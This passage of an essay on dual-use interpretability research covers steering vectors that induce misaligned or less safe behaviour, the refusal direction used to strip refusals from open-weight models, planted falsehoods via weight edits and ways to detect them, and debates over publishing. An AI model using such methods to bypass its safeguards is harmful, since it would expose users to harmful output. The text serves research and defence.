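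These methods also have protective uses. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, to reduce flattery by models. The best achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on the 16 facts the researchers checked, although that is a very small test.

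It is less clear how much a persona vector helps someone who wants a malicious model, since they could instead ask an ordinary model to play a villain or fine-tune an open-weight one. Cao, Lou and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Earlier researchers had found that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues took the average difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original, and used it to steer the original. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. Overall, it gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model did, and its answers contained less irrelevant code.

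This result is worrying, but the researchers had to fine-tune a harmful model before they could calculate the direction, so steering did not save them work. It could save work for other people because, as Cao and colleagues note, developers could store ready-made directions in a database and reuse them. A direction from an unknown source is hard to judge by looking at it.

### When harmless steering weakens safety

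Steering can also make a model less safe even when its user means no harm. Suppose a shop steers its chatbot to follow instructions more closely or to return its answers in a tidy format. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that such steering, learned from harmless examples, made models easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The steering made the model more likely to begin by answering, and safety training relies heavily on the first few words being a refusal. The shop's staff might never notice, because they don't ask the chatbot for anything dangerous.

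In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards various traits with no obvious connection to refusal. Some traits made the models comply with more harmful requests and others with fewer. A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. The angle between the trait's direction and the refusal direction predicted it much better, accounting for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models but almost none in the smallest.

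Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that removing the part of a steering direction that overlaps with the refusal direction was not enough to preserve safety, probably because models have several ways of producing a refusal. They instead searched for and removed the part of each steering direction that damaged safety most, while requiring that the steering keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse harmless requests more often. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over several kinds of attack.

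| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering without the refusal overlap | Steering with Li and Kasneci's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Steering alone added between 10 and 18 percentage points to the attackers' success, and the correction removed nearly all of that increase or more than all of it. The researchers tested only three behaviours, which they chose because steering works especially well on them.

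Steering can also change more than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured nine aspects of safety, including bias and invented facts, and found that steering one routinely affected others. *STR* (2026) cites work that maps and forecasts such side effects across 67 behaviours. A developer who adds a steering direction should therefore repeat the model's safety tests, as after fine-tuning.

### Detecting a tampered model

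Someone who has the original weights can easily tell that a file has changed. The developer publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, and anyone who downloads a copy can calculate its hash and compare them. A school that checked its copy of GPT-J this way would have rejected Mithril Security's version. But compressing a model or fine-tuning it for a good reason also changes the hash, and many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of others.

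Subtracting the original weights from the new ones reveals more. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where every row of the difference is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Normal training would almost never leave this pattern. An attacker could hide it by then fine-tuning the whole model, though this might also weaken the planted fact.

If the original is unavailable, the edit may still be detectable. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a system on hundreds of edited matrices to identify the planted answer from the weights alone. For ROME edits, it was right 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 91% on the more recent Qwen 2.5. It returns only the answer, such as "microchips", so an investigator still has to work out which question the attacker targeted.

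The researchers also found a way to undo edits. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, with the strongest first:

$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

An edit has to be strong to override what the model has already learned, so it tends to appear among the first few patterns. Removing up to 15 of them restored the model's original answer for as many as 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen 2.5. In Qwen, the planted answer remained about a quarter of the time. The main tests used one edit per model and known editing methods. An attacker who knew about the defence might find a less conspicuous way to edit. Youssef and colleagues can also detect edits, but they can't tell whether an edit was malicious, because an update about the German chancellor leaves the same kind of trace as a lie about vaccines.

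Another defense is a provenance record, which documents how a model was made. Huynh and Hardouin argue that publishing the training data and code is not enough, because randomness in the hardware makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and repeating the training would often cost too much. They propose a cryptographic certificate that ties a model to the data and code that produced it. The certificate would expose an edit made after training but not a falsehood already in the training data, and it helps only if the people who download models check it. Hugging Face's spokesperson also suggested safer file formats, which can stop a download from running hidden code but cannot remove a false fact from the weights.

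People who use a chatbot over the internet can't make any of these checks, because the company that runs it holds the weights. Even with the weights, they couldn't detect steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. They can still compare an important answer with another source. When Meng and colleagues published ROME, they similarly advised against treating language models as an authority on facts in critical settings.

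## The dispute over whether interpretability research speeds up AI

The other main argument against publishing interpretability research is that it may speed up AI development. Understanding a model may help developers build a stronger one, and the sooner very powerful AI arrives, the less time people have to learn how to control it. Unlike the harms described so far, such as reading a stranger's messages or planting a lie in a model, this could happen without an attacker.

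Safety researchers argued mostly in the abstract about whether interpretability research speeds up AI until December 2022, when the designers of H3, a new kind of language model, credited interpretability work at Anthropic with part of the idea.

### What H3 borrowed

H3, named after the children's game Hungry Hungry Hippos, is an architecture, meaning the basic design of a network before training. Its designers wanted to replace attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, with something that needed less computation. Attention compares each token with the others in the text, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation.

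Earlier in 2022, Anthropic researchers had explained how attention lets a transformer continue a pattern. Given the letters A B C A B, a model predicts C. The researchers traced this to attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. A head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it, so the C is marked as following a B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in a later layer finds the C, which is marked as following a B, and copies it. The researchers called this later head an induction head.

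H3's designers were interested in a similar test called associative recall. A model reads pairs such as "k 4, m 7, p 2" and has to supply the 7 when "m" appears again. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), an online post that drew attention to the connection, quotes the H3 paper's sketch of how two layers of attention could pass this test. The designers wrote that the induction-head research had inspired the sketch.

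They then tried to get the same ability from a state space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* defines this type of model with two equations:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here *x_t* is the current input, *h_t* is the memory and *y_t* is the output. *A* controls how much of the old memory is kept, *B* how much of the new input enters it, and *C* what the model reads out. Early versions used the same *A* and *B* at every step. Suppose the memory is a single number, *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 1. After the inputs 8, 0 and 0, the memory goes from 8 to 4 to 2. Because *A* is fixed, what remains of the 8 halves at each step, whether it stood for the murderer's name in a detective story or for a comma.

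*The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (2023), from Hazy Research, the Stanford lab that worked on H3, describes a design that alternates two operations. One carries information along the text. The other multiplies numbers computed from the input, which lets the model compare stored information with the text it is processing. The computation required grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. In the designers' own tests, H3 came close to a transformer at predicting web text, and a small hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

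The designers used an explanation of how transformers recall information to work out what their less compute-intensive model was missing. The repair was incomplete, though, and when other researchers later compared several architectures on associative recall, transformers succeeded while H3 and its successor, Hyena, failed.

### From H3 to Mamba

Hyena's designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" several influences, including research on the inner workings of transformers. People are generous in acknowledgements, so this is weak evidence that the designers needed this research.

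*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggests that neither H3 nor Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer. But it reports more concern about the risks of publishing, because the two papers showed that the worry about interpretability research speeding up AI was more than theoretical.

Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied under the post that the case should hardly change anyone's mind. Researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, and as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had reached the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into a network stop helping once developers train bigger networks. But Chan admitted that this record is weak evidence. If very few new ideas of any kind last, one would expect a string of failures, and a single success could still matter a great deal.

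Mamba, which appeared in December 2023, looked more like a success. It lets *A* and *B* depend on the current token. The model can replace the old memory at an important word by setting *A* close to 0 and *B* high. It can leave the memory alone at a comma by setting *A* close to 1 and *B* close to 0, so the 8 in the example above would stay at 8. By Chan's account, Mamba learned as much as modern transformers from a given amount of computing, and took much less computing to run, because the work of producing each new token does not grow with the length of the text.

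The Mamba paper also cited the induction-head research, which led Chan to think that the earlier reply, that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve leading models, now looked "substantially weaker". Chan called this line of models the strongest argument that interpretability has helped make AI more capable.

Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. People had studied models on toy tasks long before, and Mamba's designers didn't use the tests from the induction-head paper. Someone replying to Chan pointed out that Mamba, unlike transformers, can't copy a text of arbitrary length, because its memory has a fixed size.

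Another reply suggested combining a Mamba-like model with a little attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models, all from 2025, now mix Mamba layers with attention layers, so the prediction that this line of work would lead nowhere was wrong. It is much harder to say whether developers would have built these models without the research on induction heads, and I would not give one cited paper a large share of the credit.

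### Weighing safety against speed

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the main text of the debate, partly because people on Twitter were worried about H3. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

They start with the benefits of publishing. Alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, is probably too hard for a few small groups that cannot see each other's work. Newcomers rarely see private documents, and researchers check their results more carefully when strangers will read them.

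But they also describe three ways interpretability could make AI more capable. Trying to make a network easier to understand might directly improve it, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might inspire someone else's design, as happened with the H3 architecture. Or developers might use interpretability tools to check more quickly whether a model has learned what they wanted.

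Their most important premise is that interpretability research that is more useful for safety is probably also more useful for building stronger AI. If so, the lack of harm so far offers little reassurance, because it might only mean that interpretability is still too weak to have much effect. They also expect a few results to account for most of the effect. A researcher who has published five minor findings without trouble has therefore learned little about what a major one would do, and nobody can take back a major finding once it is published.

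From these premises they conclude that there is no general answer, and that the decision depends on how much a result helps alignment relative to capability. As an invented example, suppose safety research needs ten more years at its present speed, and dangerous AI is eight years away. A result that makes safety research 10% faster and AI development 2% faster shortens these to about 9.1 and 7.8 years, so safety research finishes about 1.2 years after dangerous AI arrives instead of two. If the same result made AI development 15% faster, dangerous AI would arrive in about seven years and the gap would grow to slightly more than two years. But nobody knows the real numbers, especially before publication.

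As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that basic insights into how networks learn carry the most risk, probes carry less, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. They would show the riskiest work only to a small, trusted group at first.

### A closed network

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of several people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan printed, would go further. If he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large community whose members share interpretability findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. Members would promise not to use the findings to make AI more capable.

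Soares was mainly predicting what would happen if interpretability research goes well, rather than calling for immediate secrecy. He guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that a field good enough to make AI safe would first find major ways of improving AI, and so would have to stop publishing openly before it had finished. He also thought that people who want secrecy should seek it first for research explicitly aimed at making AI more capable.

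Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor, explained why the dangerous insights might come first. He thinks alignment requires researchers to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. Anyone who could do that, he argued, could probably also design something much better than today's networks, which developers found mostly through poorly informed guesswork. One commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, where the same theory underlies both bombs and reactors.

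James Payor objected that if the field seeks prestige from people who build AI, they will give most of it to work that helps them build faster. *barriers to mechanistic interpretability for agi safety*, a post based on a talk at MIT, concludes that the research is likely to be dangerous on balance by default, partly because researchers publish in an adversarial environment. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* raises the possibility that the tools will help AI systems improve themselves, in which case a promise by human researchers would offer less protection.

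A network like Soares's depends on members keeping a promise that outsiders can't check, and it has to decide whom to admit. One commenter said that Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, was then the largest publisher of interpretability research. Another replied that Anthropic's interpretability team was not itself trying to make models more capable. They disagreed about how much that mattered when the rest of the company was trying to.

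### The case against special caution

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it. In his view, if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models, but he considered the indirect effects too hard to trace and worried that trying would paralyse a young field. A contributor who signed only as Richard favoured publishing almost all interpretability research and thought the safety community had much bigger things to worry about.

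Stephen Casper questioned why interpretability should be singled out. He argued that any basic research on machine learning might help developers, and that many methods that make a network easier to understand also make it perform worse, though he named model editing as an exception. He pointed instead to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that was by then "changing the world". Induction heads, a finding from interpretability research, seem rather unimportant by comparison.

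Some of the strongest arguments came from the comments under Hobbhahn and Chan's post. One commenter reasoned that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on making AI more capable, a public result will speed up interpretability work far more in relative terms. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that academics will publish something whatever safety researchers decide, and that if academics become interested in interpretability, they may write fewer papers on making models more capable.

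The same imbalance can support the opposite conclusion. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one reader argued that capability researchers will get most of the benefit from a general discovery, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. This reader preferred research aimed narrowly at what models value. Another replied that a single workable approach to a hard problem could be worth much more than one more solution to an easy problem that already has many. I find this reply partly persuasive, but it assumes that interpretability will produce a workable approach to alignment, which is in doubt.

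Nobody in the debate came much closer to a measurement than two commenters who discussed odds for a bet. One believed that Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on interpretability, had written some of the most useful reading for machine-learning engineers. The other doubted that good engineers, if surveyed, would put any of his writing in their top ten.

### Do defenders gain more?

Hobbhahn had earlier made a more hopeful argument in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, borrowing from biosecurity. A scientist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine has certainly created a danger and may never find the vaccine. Better ventilation protects people from many viruses and gives an attacker almost nothing. Hobbhahn thinks that much of interpretability is closer to ventilation, for six reasons:

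- A tool that exposes dangerous behaviour is useful at once, but a developer who learns something from it still has to invent an improvement.
- Researchers can use it on existing models, without first building a more dangerous one.
- They can use it during training, before anyone releases the model.
- Methods developed for one kind of network often carry over to others.
- If researchers manage to automate the tools, they could examine new models quickly.
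- Safety almost certainly requires understanding, while developers can improve a model by trial and error.

The last reason is the most important, and people dispute it from both sides. Bushnaq expects real understanding to beat trial and error once anyone has it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, another method would probably work better. If that is right, the research adds little danger and little safety, which weakens the case for tolerating any risk from it.

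Hobbhahn accepts that a close study of one phenomenon may have almost none of this advantage. His example is Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. If developers understood grokking better, they might train models faster. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the leading ones. Both thought Nanda was right to publish it.

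The argument also applies only to the danger of speeding up AI. Its first reason fails for the refusal direction, because anyone with a model's weights could use that discovery to remove the model's refusals without inventing anything new.

### Attention sinks

By 2025, some defenders of interpretability were citing its usefulness to developers in its favour. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford researcher Potts (2025), responds to people who think the field has achieved nothing. His examples of success include induction heads and H3. He also says studies of how attention behaves have led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. Soares and Payor could cite the same examples as reasons for secrecy.

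One of these studies concerned attention sinks. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention, adding up to 1, among the tokens it can see. When none of them is relevant, it still has to put the attention somewhere, and researchers found that heads tend to dump it on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. One remedy adds a number to the bottom of the fraction that sets each token's share:

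$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here *s_i* is the head's relevance score for token *i*, and the model learns *b* during training. Suppose a head processes two irrelevant tokens, each with a score of 0. Without the extra term, each gets half of the attention. If *e^b* is 8, each gets a tenth, so together they get only a fifth. OpenAI built a term like this into its gpt-oss models, whose weights it released in August 2025, and compared the design to the earlier work on attention sinks.

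This is better evidence than H3 that studying a model's internals can change how a leading company builds its models. But it depends on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts concedes that much of the work on attention was informal analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error, rather than the structured work most interpretability researchers do. Someone who counts only the reverse-engineering of circuits would find far fewer examples. Interpretability can also change training to improve safety, as when Yu and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction during training to make models harder to trick.

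The public record for 2025 and 2026 is probably incomplete. Companies rarely explain how they train their closed models, and an engineer who gets an idea from an interpretability paper has no reason to announce it.

### Why this harm is hard to measure

In the misuse cases, researchers could measure how much an explanation helped an attack by running the attack with and without it. To measure how much the induction-head paper sped up AI, they would need to compare the past four years with what would have happened if nobody had published it. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of AI progress by about 10%. No experiment could confirm that guess, and a single paper would have a far smaller effect.

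When the result is a method, a partial test is to apply it to a model and record how much the model's scores change on tests of safety and general ability. This would work for a new training method, but it would miss an idea that someone reads about and uses in a different design, as happened with H3.

Speeding up AI also differs from an attack in who benefits and who is harmed. An attacker who reconstructs a loan application harms the applicant. A developer who uses interpretability research to build a better model may have good intentions and satisfied customers, and any harm would fall on everyone, because there would be less time to prepare for powerful AI. People who expect powerful AI to be safe, or who want its benefits soon, would not call this harm.

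As a result, the two concerns can lead to opposite judgements of the same work.

| Research | Misuse | Help in building stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Thousands of models without refusals | Little |
| Probes | Could profile users | Little, in Hobbhahn and Chan's view |
| Induction heads | None known | Helped inspire H3, Hyena and Mamba |
| A full account of superposition | Unclear | Possibly very large |

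Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. This is called superposition, and nobody has fully explained it. Hobbhahn and Chan think a breakthrough could greatly improve understanding of language models, but might also cut the computing needed to run transformers by a factor of ten. A reviewer who looked only for privacy leaks and ways around refusals would probably approve a paper reporting such a breakthrough.

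Many of the earlier defences don't help here either. A company can hide its models' activations from customers, limit their queries and make its explanations less precise, but its own engineers still have full access to the models and can read the same papers as everyone else.

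## How to decide what interpretability work to publish

A researcher who discovers how a model refuses requests, or how to make it reveal personal data, has to decide how much to publish, whether to release the code and whom to tell first. Researchers mostly make these decisions themselves, although some conferences require them to describe the risks.

### Checklists and impact statements

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a "broader impact statement" in 2020 and introduced a checklist the following year. The checklist now has 16 questions. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) includes the full list with its answers. Authors answer each question yes, no or not applicable, and add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but generally not for answering "no".

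One question is whether the paper discusses possible harm to society. Under the guidance, which mentions surveillance and privacy, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use. Another question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

Some authors say explicitly how their work could be misused. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents open-source software with more than 25 ready-made interpretability methods. Poupart warns that making these methods easier for non-experts to use could lead to more abuse, such as bypassing a model's safety measures. The only precaution Poupart takes is to ask users to be careful.

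*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find how concepts inside a model influence one another. The researchers warn that such insight could help people manipulate models or expose private training data, yet they answer the safeguards question with "the paper poses no such risks". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the question concerns risky data and models, while the researchers supplied code for repeating their experiments.

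Balasubramanian and Feizi answer the question of harm to society with only "No significant societal impact". Their system, HARP, gives a language model agent a searchable store of 26 million activations. The agent uses it to work out what a new activation represents and to build a probe for it. In one test, HARP identified which gender a model had assumed for its user 94% of the time. This would help anyone who wanted to profile users through a model's activations.

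In fairness, other researchers had trained the test models to assume either that every user was male or that every user was female. HARP therefore detected this trained assumption, not anyone's real gender. Explaining this in two sentences would have been a better answer.

Three papers are far too few to show which kind of answer is typical, but authors can clearly complete the form and leave out a fairly obvious misuse.

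### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and other groups, spent two years consulting researchers about publication. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what a paper contributes and why they did the work, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it took.
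- They should make discussing those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans.
- Leaders should also commend people who point out risks, who may otherwise fear losing funding or a publication.
- Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously the authors have considered the consequences.
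- They should set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

The computing figure matters because readers can use it to estimate how many other people could afford to repeat the work. The Partnership advises authors to focus their discussion of consequences on what their own paper makes newly possible, which is close to the idea of added harm. Otherwise, every paper on face recognition would include the same paragraph about surveillance.

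Current practice at NeurIPS matches some of this. The 2026 checklist covers a paper's contribution, computing and social effects, and the conference's ethics reviewers see the answers. The white paper did not prompt the checklist, because NeurIPS announced it about six weeks earlier and the Partnership on AI cites it as a good example. It is harder to tell whether research leaders followed the advice meant for them. In 2021 the Partnership noted that some companies already reviewed their research internally but rarely published the details, so outsiders had little to compare.

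### Who gains from a publication

A checklist records risks but doesn't help anyone weigh them. The most useful guide for that is the framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). They wrote it after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but at first held back the larger versions, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI.

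Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it if they read the paper. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without rare skills or expensive equipment. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing code extends the zone to less skilled people, and releasing a trained model extends it to people who can't afford to train one.

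Research meant to help defenders can also help attackers. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a defence that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The researchers found features that control refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and turned them up, so the model refused more unsafe requests. An attacker with the weights could try turning the same features down to make it refuse less.

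For defenders, the framework also starts with whether they already had the knowledge, since a warning about a well-known danger achieves little. The benefit of publishing then depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it.

Judged by these questions, the case for publishing is strong for software flaws, because a company can often repair one within weeks and send the repair to every customer automatically. The case is much weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. The case is weaker still for uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear bomb.

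Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to the case of locks, because AI can imitate people and so the weakness it exploits is often a social habit. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes offers limited protection, because attackers can train against it, and screening every phone call would be expensive and intrusive. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which gain less from publication because they are likely to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

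This argument was mainly about fake text and voices, and it only partly fits interpretability. Many interpretability findings concern a weakness in a model, which a company can fix for all its customers at once if it runs the model itself. But training a new defence into a model is slower and less certain than correcting a line of code, and no fix reaches the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Other findings do exploit something social, such as a person's writing style, and someone who has posted under a pseudonym for ten years can't change how they wrote.

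### Whether someone else would publish anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish a risky paper to consider what would happen if everyone in the field followed the same policy. They would exclude from the decision the common arguments that another group would soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds little to what is already public.

Suppose ten papers in turn each reduce the effort an attack takes by 10%. Every author can truthfully call the contribution small, but after the tenth paper the attack takes only 35% of the original effort. Added harm is still the right measure of what one paper did, but it is less reliable as a rule for deciding what to publish, because many small contributions across a field can add up to a lot of harm.

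However, a researcher who holds work back alone may lose the credit and achieve nothing. The Partnership on AI lists several ways this could happen. For example, a competitor could launch a similar system during the delay, or a conference that requires authors to publish their data could reject the paper. I think Shevlane and Dafoe are right about how a conference or a funder should set its rules, but their test is demanding for a doctoral student who needs a publication.

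The framework deals mainly with intentional misuse. It deliberately leaves out the worry about faster AI development and the ordinary benefits of science. Because it doesn't count those benefits, a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### From full release to silence

A researcher can publish all of the results, code, data and trained models, or only some of them, and can choose when to release each part and to whom.

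Researchers have released many interpretability tools and findings in full, including TDHook and the refusal direction. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In 2025, Anthropic released open-source software for tracing computations inside language models. Both work on models with public weights, so neither release let outsiders look inside the company's leading closed models.

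Balasubramanian and Feizi's study shows how such openness can help auditors learn the limits of the sparse autoencoders they rely on. Because Gemma Scope is public, the researchers could compare it with HARP, and Gemma Scope did worse in every test. For example, when they tried to recover a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, the autoencoder succeeded 51% of the time and HARP 73%.

Some researchers publish results without the tools. Marchyok and colleagues, who found directions that make models reveal more personal data, printed their algorithm but did not link to any code in the main text. Leaving out code stops people who can't program, but coding agents have probably made that barrier weaker than it was in 2020. Balasubramanian and Feizi used Anthropic's Claude Code to implement some of their experiments. Someone malicious could give a similar agent a published algorithm,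 though the agent might refuse to help.

Researchers can also tell the developer first and publish after a delay. Barez and colleagues recommend this for detailed accounts of how deployed models fail, but documented cases from interpretability are hard to find. Part of the difficulty, according to the Partnership on AI, is that some problems have nobody responsible for fixing them. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows, but nobody is responsible for the fact that people believe realistic videos. Interpretability researchers usually know whose model they studied, but warning the developer does little once the weights are public.

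A delay also gives other people time to catch up. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was pointless. To protect researchers who wait, the Partnership suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the finished paper. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but the researchers can use it later to prove that the paper existed when they published the hash.

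Controlled access means letting people use a tool without giving them a copy. In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, a service that let customers steer Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Goodfire's computers. Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

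Less than three weeks later, Goodfire announced open-source sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Llama model. Whatever the company left out of those files, people who run them on their own machines don't have to go through Ember's filters. They could also calculate a steering direction from the public weights. The safeguards therefore mainly affect people who lack the hardware or skill to do this themselves. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, because these people gain the most from a paid service that offers models without refusals.

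The last option is to publish nothing. The public never hears about work that is successfully kept secret, so the lack of examples doesn't show that this is rare. Secrecy also makes motives hard to check. The Partnership warns that a company could keep a discovery secret for commercial reasons and call this responsible.

### Withholding details without restricting the field

In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that researchers should weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and "avoid publishing them when warranted". For example, an account of how a model recognises a dangerous request could help an attacker write one that it doesn't recognise. This advice can look inconsistent with their view that dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research. They argue that openness allows other people to repeat the work and find failures that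 would otherwise stay hidden.

Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because one is about particular details and the other is about a whole field. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered removing parts of a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. An editor could favour that without wanting to shut down virology.

Barez and colleagues would sometimes withhold details where a mistake would be most dangerous, but that is also where outside scrutiny is most valuable. If a company announces that it has found the mechanism behind deception in its model but won't describe it, nobody else can check whether the mechanism is real or complete. In an example from the survey, researchers published an explanation of how small networks learn a certain kind of algebra, a second group argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third group found that both were incomplete.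 If the first explanation had stayed private, the people relying on it would have kept believing it.

Another of the survey's recommendations offers a way to reconcile the two. Barez and colleagues suggest that developers test their systems against attackers who know the safeguards completely. If a safeguard passes, publishing how it works should do little harm. If it fails, withholding the details gives the developer time to repair it, and the secrecy can end when the repair is ready. Trusted outsiders could check the work in the meantime. This approach works only for a system that someone can still repair. It is also my own reading of the survey, which sets no time limit on withholding and doesn't define when it is "warranted".

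They mostly publish openly themselves. The survey explains how to steer and edit models, gives worked examples, and includes code notebooks that reproduce important findings. Most of these methods were already public, so publishing them fits their advice, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept earlier publication as an excuse.

### Two findings compared

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have different answers for the refusal direction and for the directions that increase leaks of personal data, although the two cases seem similar. Both require the model's weights, and defenders can use both by reversing the steering.

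| Question | Refusal direction | Leakage directions |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers manage without it? | Yes, by fine-tuning, with more money and skill | Largely, by prompting alone |
| Can they use it? | Easily, or they can download the result | With difficulty, and they can't choose a victim |
| Is there a fix? | Partial for closed models, weak for open weights | Partial, such as training with differential privacy |
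| Can the fix reach everyone? | Not copies already downloaded | Not copies already downloaded |

The findings differ most in how easily attackers can use them. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else, which greatly increases the number of attackers who benefit. The leakage directions are harder to exploit because only the developer has the training data needed to tell real names and numbers from invented ones. They are therefore more useful to the developer than to an attacker, which is unusual in security.

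The potential harm also differs. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the more harm an attack could do, the larger the effect of publishing, whether that effect is good or bad overall. For the refusal direction, the harm depends on how capable open-weight models are, while for the leakage directions it depends more on what personal data the developer collected.

For closed models, publishing the refusal direction probably helped defenders more than attackers. Outsiders can't alter those models' activations, while developers learned how to train models that are harder to trick. A company that runs its own model can also steer it to refuse more, although *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that scores for factual recall and reasoning fell as the researchers strengthened the steering.

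For open-weight models, attackers have the advantage. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the defensive steering. Training-time defences protect only future releases, and not very well. The researchers argue that fine-tuning could already remove refusals, but that argument applies only to attackers who could have done the fine-tuning.

I would still have published the refusal paper, because the open-weight models of 2024 could do less damage, but I would have left out the public demonstration and done more work on defences first. Leaving out the demonstration might have delayed misuse by only a few weeks, since the method is simple. Useful defences can come from people nobody would think to warn. If I had told only the developers, Abu Shairah and colleagues, who later developed one such defence, might never have heard of the problem.

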